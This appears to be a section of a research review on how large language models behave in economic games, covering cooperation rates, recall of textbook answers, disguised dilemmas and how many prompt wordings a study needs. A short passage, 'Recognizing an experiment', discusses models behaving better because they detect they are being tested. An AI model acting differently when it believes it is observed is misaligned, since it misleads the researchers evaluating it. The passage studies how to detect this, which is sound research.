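The short reply can't be the whole cause, because Engel and colleagues also banned explanations. The payoffs probably aren't the cause either, because they favored cooperation more in the student game than in Mei and colleagues' game. Order effects lowered GPT-4's average, but even if all 95 of its cooperative answers had come in first games, it would have cooperated in only about 25% of those games.

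The number of rounds is a more promising explanation. Later rounds can make cooperation profitable, and only the student prompt ruled them out, with a statement that the two players would never meet. GPT-3.5 cooperated at about the same rate with and without later rounds, which is consistent with Lorè and Heydari's finding that the structure of a game affects its choices less.

GPT-4's tendency to split money equally may also have contributed. As with DeepSeek-V3, this tendency gives no reason to send anything when both players start with the same amount.

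The student role and the model version could matter too. Mei and colleagues used a snapshot from March 2023, while Polachek and colleagues identify the model only as ChatGPT-4.0. A direct test would use one dated snapshot and combine each role with each number of rounds, keeping everything else the same. Until someone does this, GPT-4's 92% is best treated as a first-round result from a five-round game, not as evidence of how it would play a one-shot game.

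### What a model could be reciting

The prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game appear in many textbooks, papers and websites, so they are almost certainly in the models' training data. A model could therefore repeat a learned answer without working through the payoffs, and those texts contain several different answers.

A language model's cooperation rate could come from memory whether it is low, middling or high. The model could repeat the textbook solution, which is to defect, give nothing and accept any offer. It could reproduce known human results, cooperating in perhaps 40% of prisoner's dilemmas and giving away about a quarter of the money in the dictator game. Or it could give the socially approved answer by cooperating and dividing the money equally.

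The lowest offers GPT-4 would accept, 1 dollar and 50 dollars, match the textbook answer and the socially approved answer respectively, and the assigned jobs may have prompted them. But very simple reasoning also leads to accepting 1 dollar, so that choice alone cannot show whether GPT-4 recalled the answer or worked it out.

To test whether a model relies on having seen a game before, researchers can ask it for the published results, as Horton did with GPT-3, which got them wrong. A stronger test is to change the features that make the game recognizable, such as its name or labels, while keeping its incentives. These changes should make little difference to a model that plays by the payoffs, but should alter the choices of one that relies on familiar words.

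### Disguised dilemmas

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) ran such a test on four models that anyone can download. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself and answered with only an action. The original payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The researchers then removed the game's name, rescaled the payoffs to 11, 7, 3 and 1, and replaced the labels Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. They also generated six new dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels.

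| Cooperation rate | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square labels | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |
| Average of six random dilemmas | 22% | 21% | 7% | 0% |

The word "Cooperate" affected the three larger models' choices far more than the name of the game did. These models cooperated almost all the time when the labels remained, and about half the time or less without them. The smallest model instead defected when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and often cooperated when it did not, which suggests that it had learned the textbook answer for that name. The named prompt also stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, but removing only this statement hardly changed any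 model's choices.

The researchers also estimated which action the small Llama would favor if processing stopped after each of its 32 layers. At most layers, defection was more likely. Near the end, the probability of cooperating rose to 95%, then fell to 39% in the final layer. The late rise disappeared when the actions were labeled Circle and Square.

The base model showed the same tendency, so training it as an assistant adjusted the tendency but did not create it. This counts against the idea that cooperative answers come only from human feedback, though the finding concerns one small model and its response to one pair of words.

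These rates come from repeated games, where one early defection can affect many later choices, so they are not one-shot estimates. The word effect also can't explain the best-known results, because Brookins and DeBacker labeled the choices A and B, and Mei and colleagues used "push" and "pull". A model could still rely on other kinds of recall, though, if it recognized the payoffs or the situation.

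Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models consistently defected. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) links this to the removal of loaded framing, but the models were instructed to maximize their own points, which could also explain the defection.

### Recognition, recall and calculation

A model may stop cooperating in a disguised game without having started to calculate payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 random games of several kinds, including the six dilemmas, and checked how often play came close to an exact equilibrium. The larger Qwen came close in 42% of the games and the larger Llama in none. Qwen's near-total defection in the dilemmas could reflect some grasp of the payoffs, but Llama's lower cooperation rate doesn't show general strategic skill.

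Solved examples can even make performance worse. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), these examples cut the success rate on games with two choices per player from 34% to 10%. The study suggests the examples led the models to match a template instead of solving the new game.

Models can recognize a familiar game even when it is disguised. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models on disguised versions of games such as tic-tac-toe. The models often named the original game in their written reasoning when the disguise was mild, but did so much less often when the researchers changed the numbers or told the rules as a story. They played about equally well in most versions. Researchers who disguise a prisoner's dilemma should therefore read the reasoning, where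 there is any, to see whether the model recognized the game.

### Do models retrieve the classical solution?

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) proposes a general theory of how memory makes models' decisions differ from people's. In this theory, human decisions equal the classical solution plus a correction, δ, that reflects people's limited ability to calculate. A model playing a well-known game retrieves the classical solution from its training data and avoids those limits, so its δ should be close to zero.

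This fits models that defect in one-shot games, such as DeepSeek-R1 in the student experiment. It fits the cooperative models badly. GPT-3.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and GPT-4 in the dictator game were both further from the classical solution than people were. The classical solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is never to cooperate, so δ is the cooperation rate. By Brookins and DeBacker's figures, this was 65% for GPT-3.5 and 37% for people. In the dictator game, the classical gift is zero, so δ is the amount given, which was $50 for GPT-4 and about $26 for people.

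Teo allows the classical benchmark to vary between games, but choosing a cooperative benchmark because the models cooperated would make the prediction impossible to disprove. It is more plausible that models retrieve various kinds of text, including moral advice. That explanation keeps the idea of retrieval but drops the claim that models retrieve the classical solution.

The paper contains no new experiment, and its evidence comes largely from the abstracts of fifteen studies. Its evidence table lists the size of the difference in Mei and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma as not extractable, although their full paper gives exact rates. The table also includes Brookins and DeBacker's rates, which contradict the theory's central prediction.

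Teo's proposed tests are more useful. One presents a game in at least five equivalent wordings and divides the standard deviation of δ by its average. Teo expects this ratio to stay below 0.2 for people and to be larger for answers retrieved from training text. Across Engel and colleagues' three descriptions, the ratio is about 0.15 for people, 0.12 for GPT-3.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4. This is not a proper test, because there are only three descriptions and they differ in meaning, but it shows that a model can be as stable as people while cooperating far more than the classical solution predicts.

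Another test is to use new games, after searching public training data to confirm that their payoffs and names don't appear there. This would prevent a model from reciting an exact solution, though the model might still recognize the general type of game.

### Recognizing an experiment

A model might also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. These games provide little evidence on this, mainly because the prompts already tell the model what kind of situation it is in. Polachek and colleagues told the model that it was in a study, Engel and colleagues told it that it was in an experiment, and Mei and colleagues invited it to play a game.

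The closest evidence that a model suspects an evaluation is that GPT-3.5 was more generous when the prompt mentioned a game host, though GPT-4's gift in the dictator game did not change. People also cooperate more when others can observe them, so GPT-3.5 may just be imitating human behavior. A model that names tic-tac-toe in its reasoning doesn't necessarily suspect an evaluation, since people recognize tic-tac-toe without thinking they are being tested.

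A better test would put the same choice inside an ordinary task, such as dividing shared computing time with another user's assistant, and compare the results with those from an announced experiment. The incentives would have to match across the two versions, because a realistic task may also involve duties to a client that the abstract game leaves out.

### How many wordings and disguises are enough

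The number of wordings a researcher needs depends on how much the cooperation rate varies between them. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for a model with an average rate of 65%, assuming 20 draws per wording.

| Standard deviation between wordings | 5 wordings | 15 wordings | 50 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | ±15 points | ±7 points | ±3 points |
| 15 points | ±23 points | ±10 points | ±5 points |
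| 34 points | ±43 points | ±19 points | ±10 points |

Five wordings are enough to reveal a serious problem but usually too few to estimate the rate well. A sensible approach is to start with five, measure how much the rate varies across them, and use about 15 if the variation is moderate or 50 if it is large.

The wordings should differ in more than punctuation but describe the same choice. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) describes a way to produce many of them, in which crowdworkers and language models invent scenarios and explain why both sides would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and why each would still gain by defecting. Scenarios that fail either condition are not prisoner's dilemmas and can be discarded. Descriptions that change the moral meaning of the choice, such as price-fixing, should have their cooperation rates reported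 separately, because averaging them with neutral ones would hide a real difference.

Each session should contain one game, with its options in random order. Researchers who need several games per session should use every order of the games equally often and report results from the first game separately.

Researchers also need more than one disguised version of a game. Llama 3 70B's cooperation ranged from 7% to 39% across the six random dilemmas, so even six games give its average only to within about 15 points. With 15 familiar and 15 disguised versions, and a moderate spread between wordings, a researcher would have a little over an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. The disguised versions should use new labels, new payoffs and new stories in separate combinations, so the researcher can tell which change made the difference. People should play a sample of the same versions,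 since some disguises may just make the game harder to understand.
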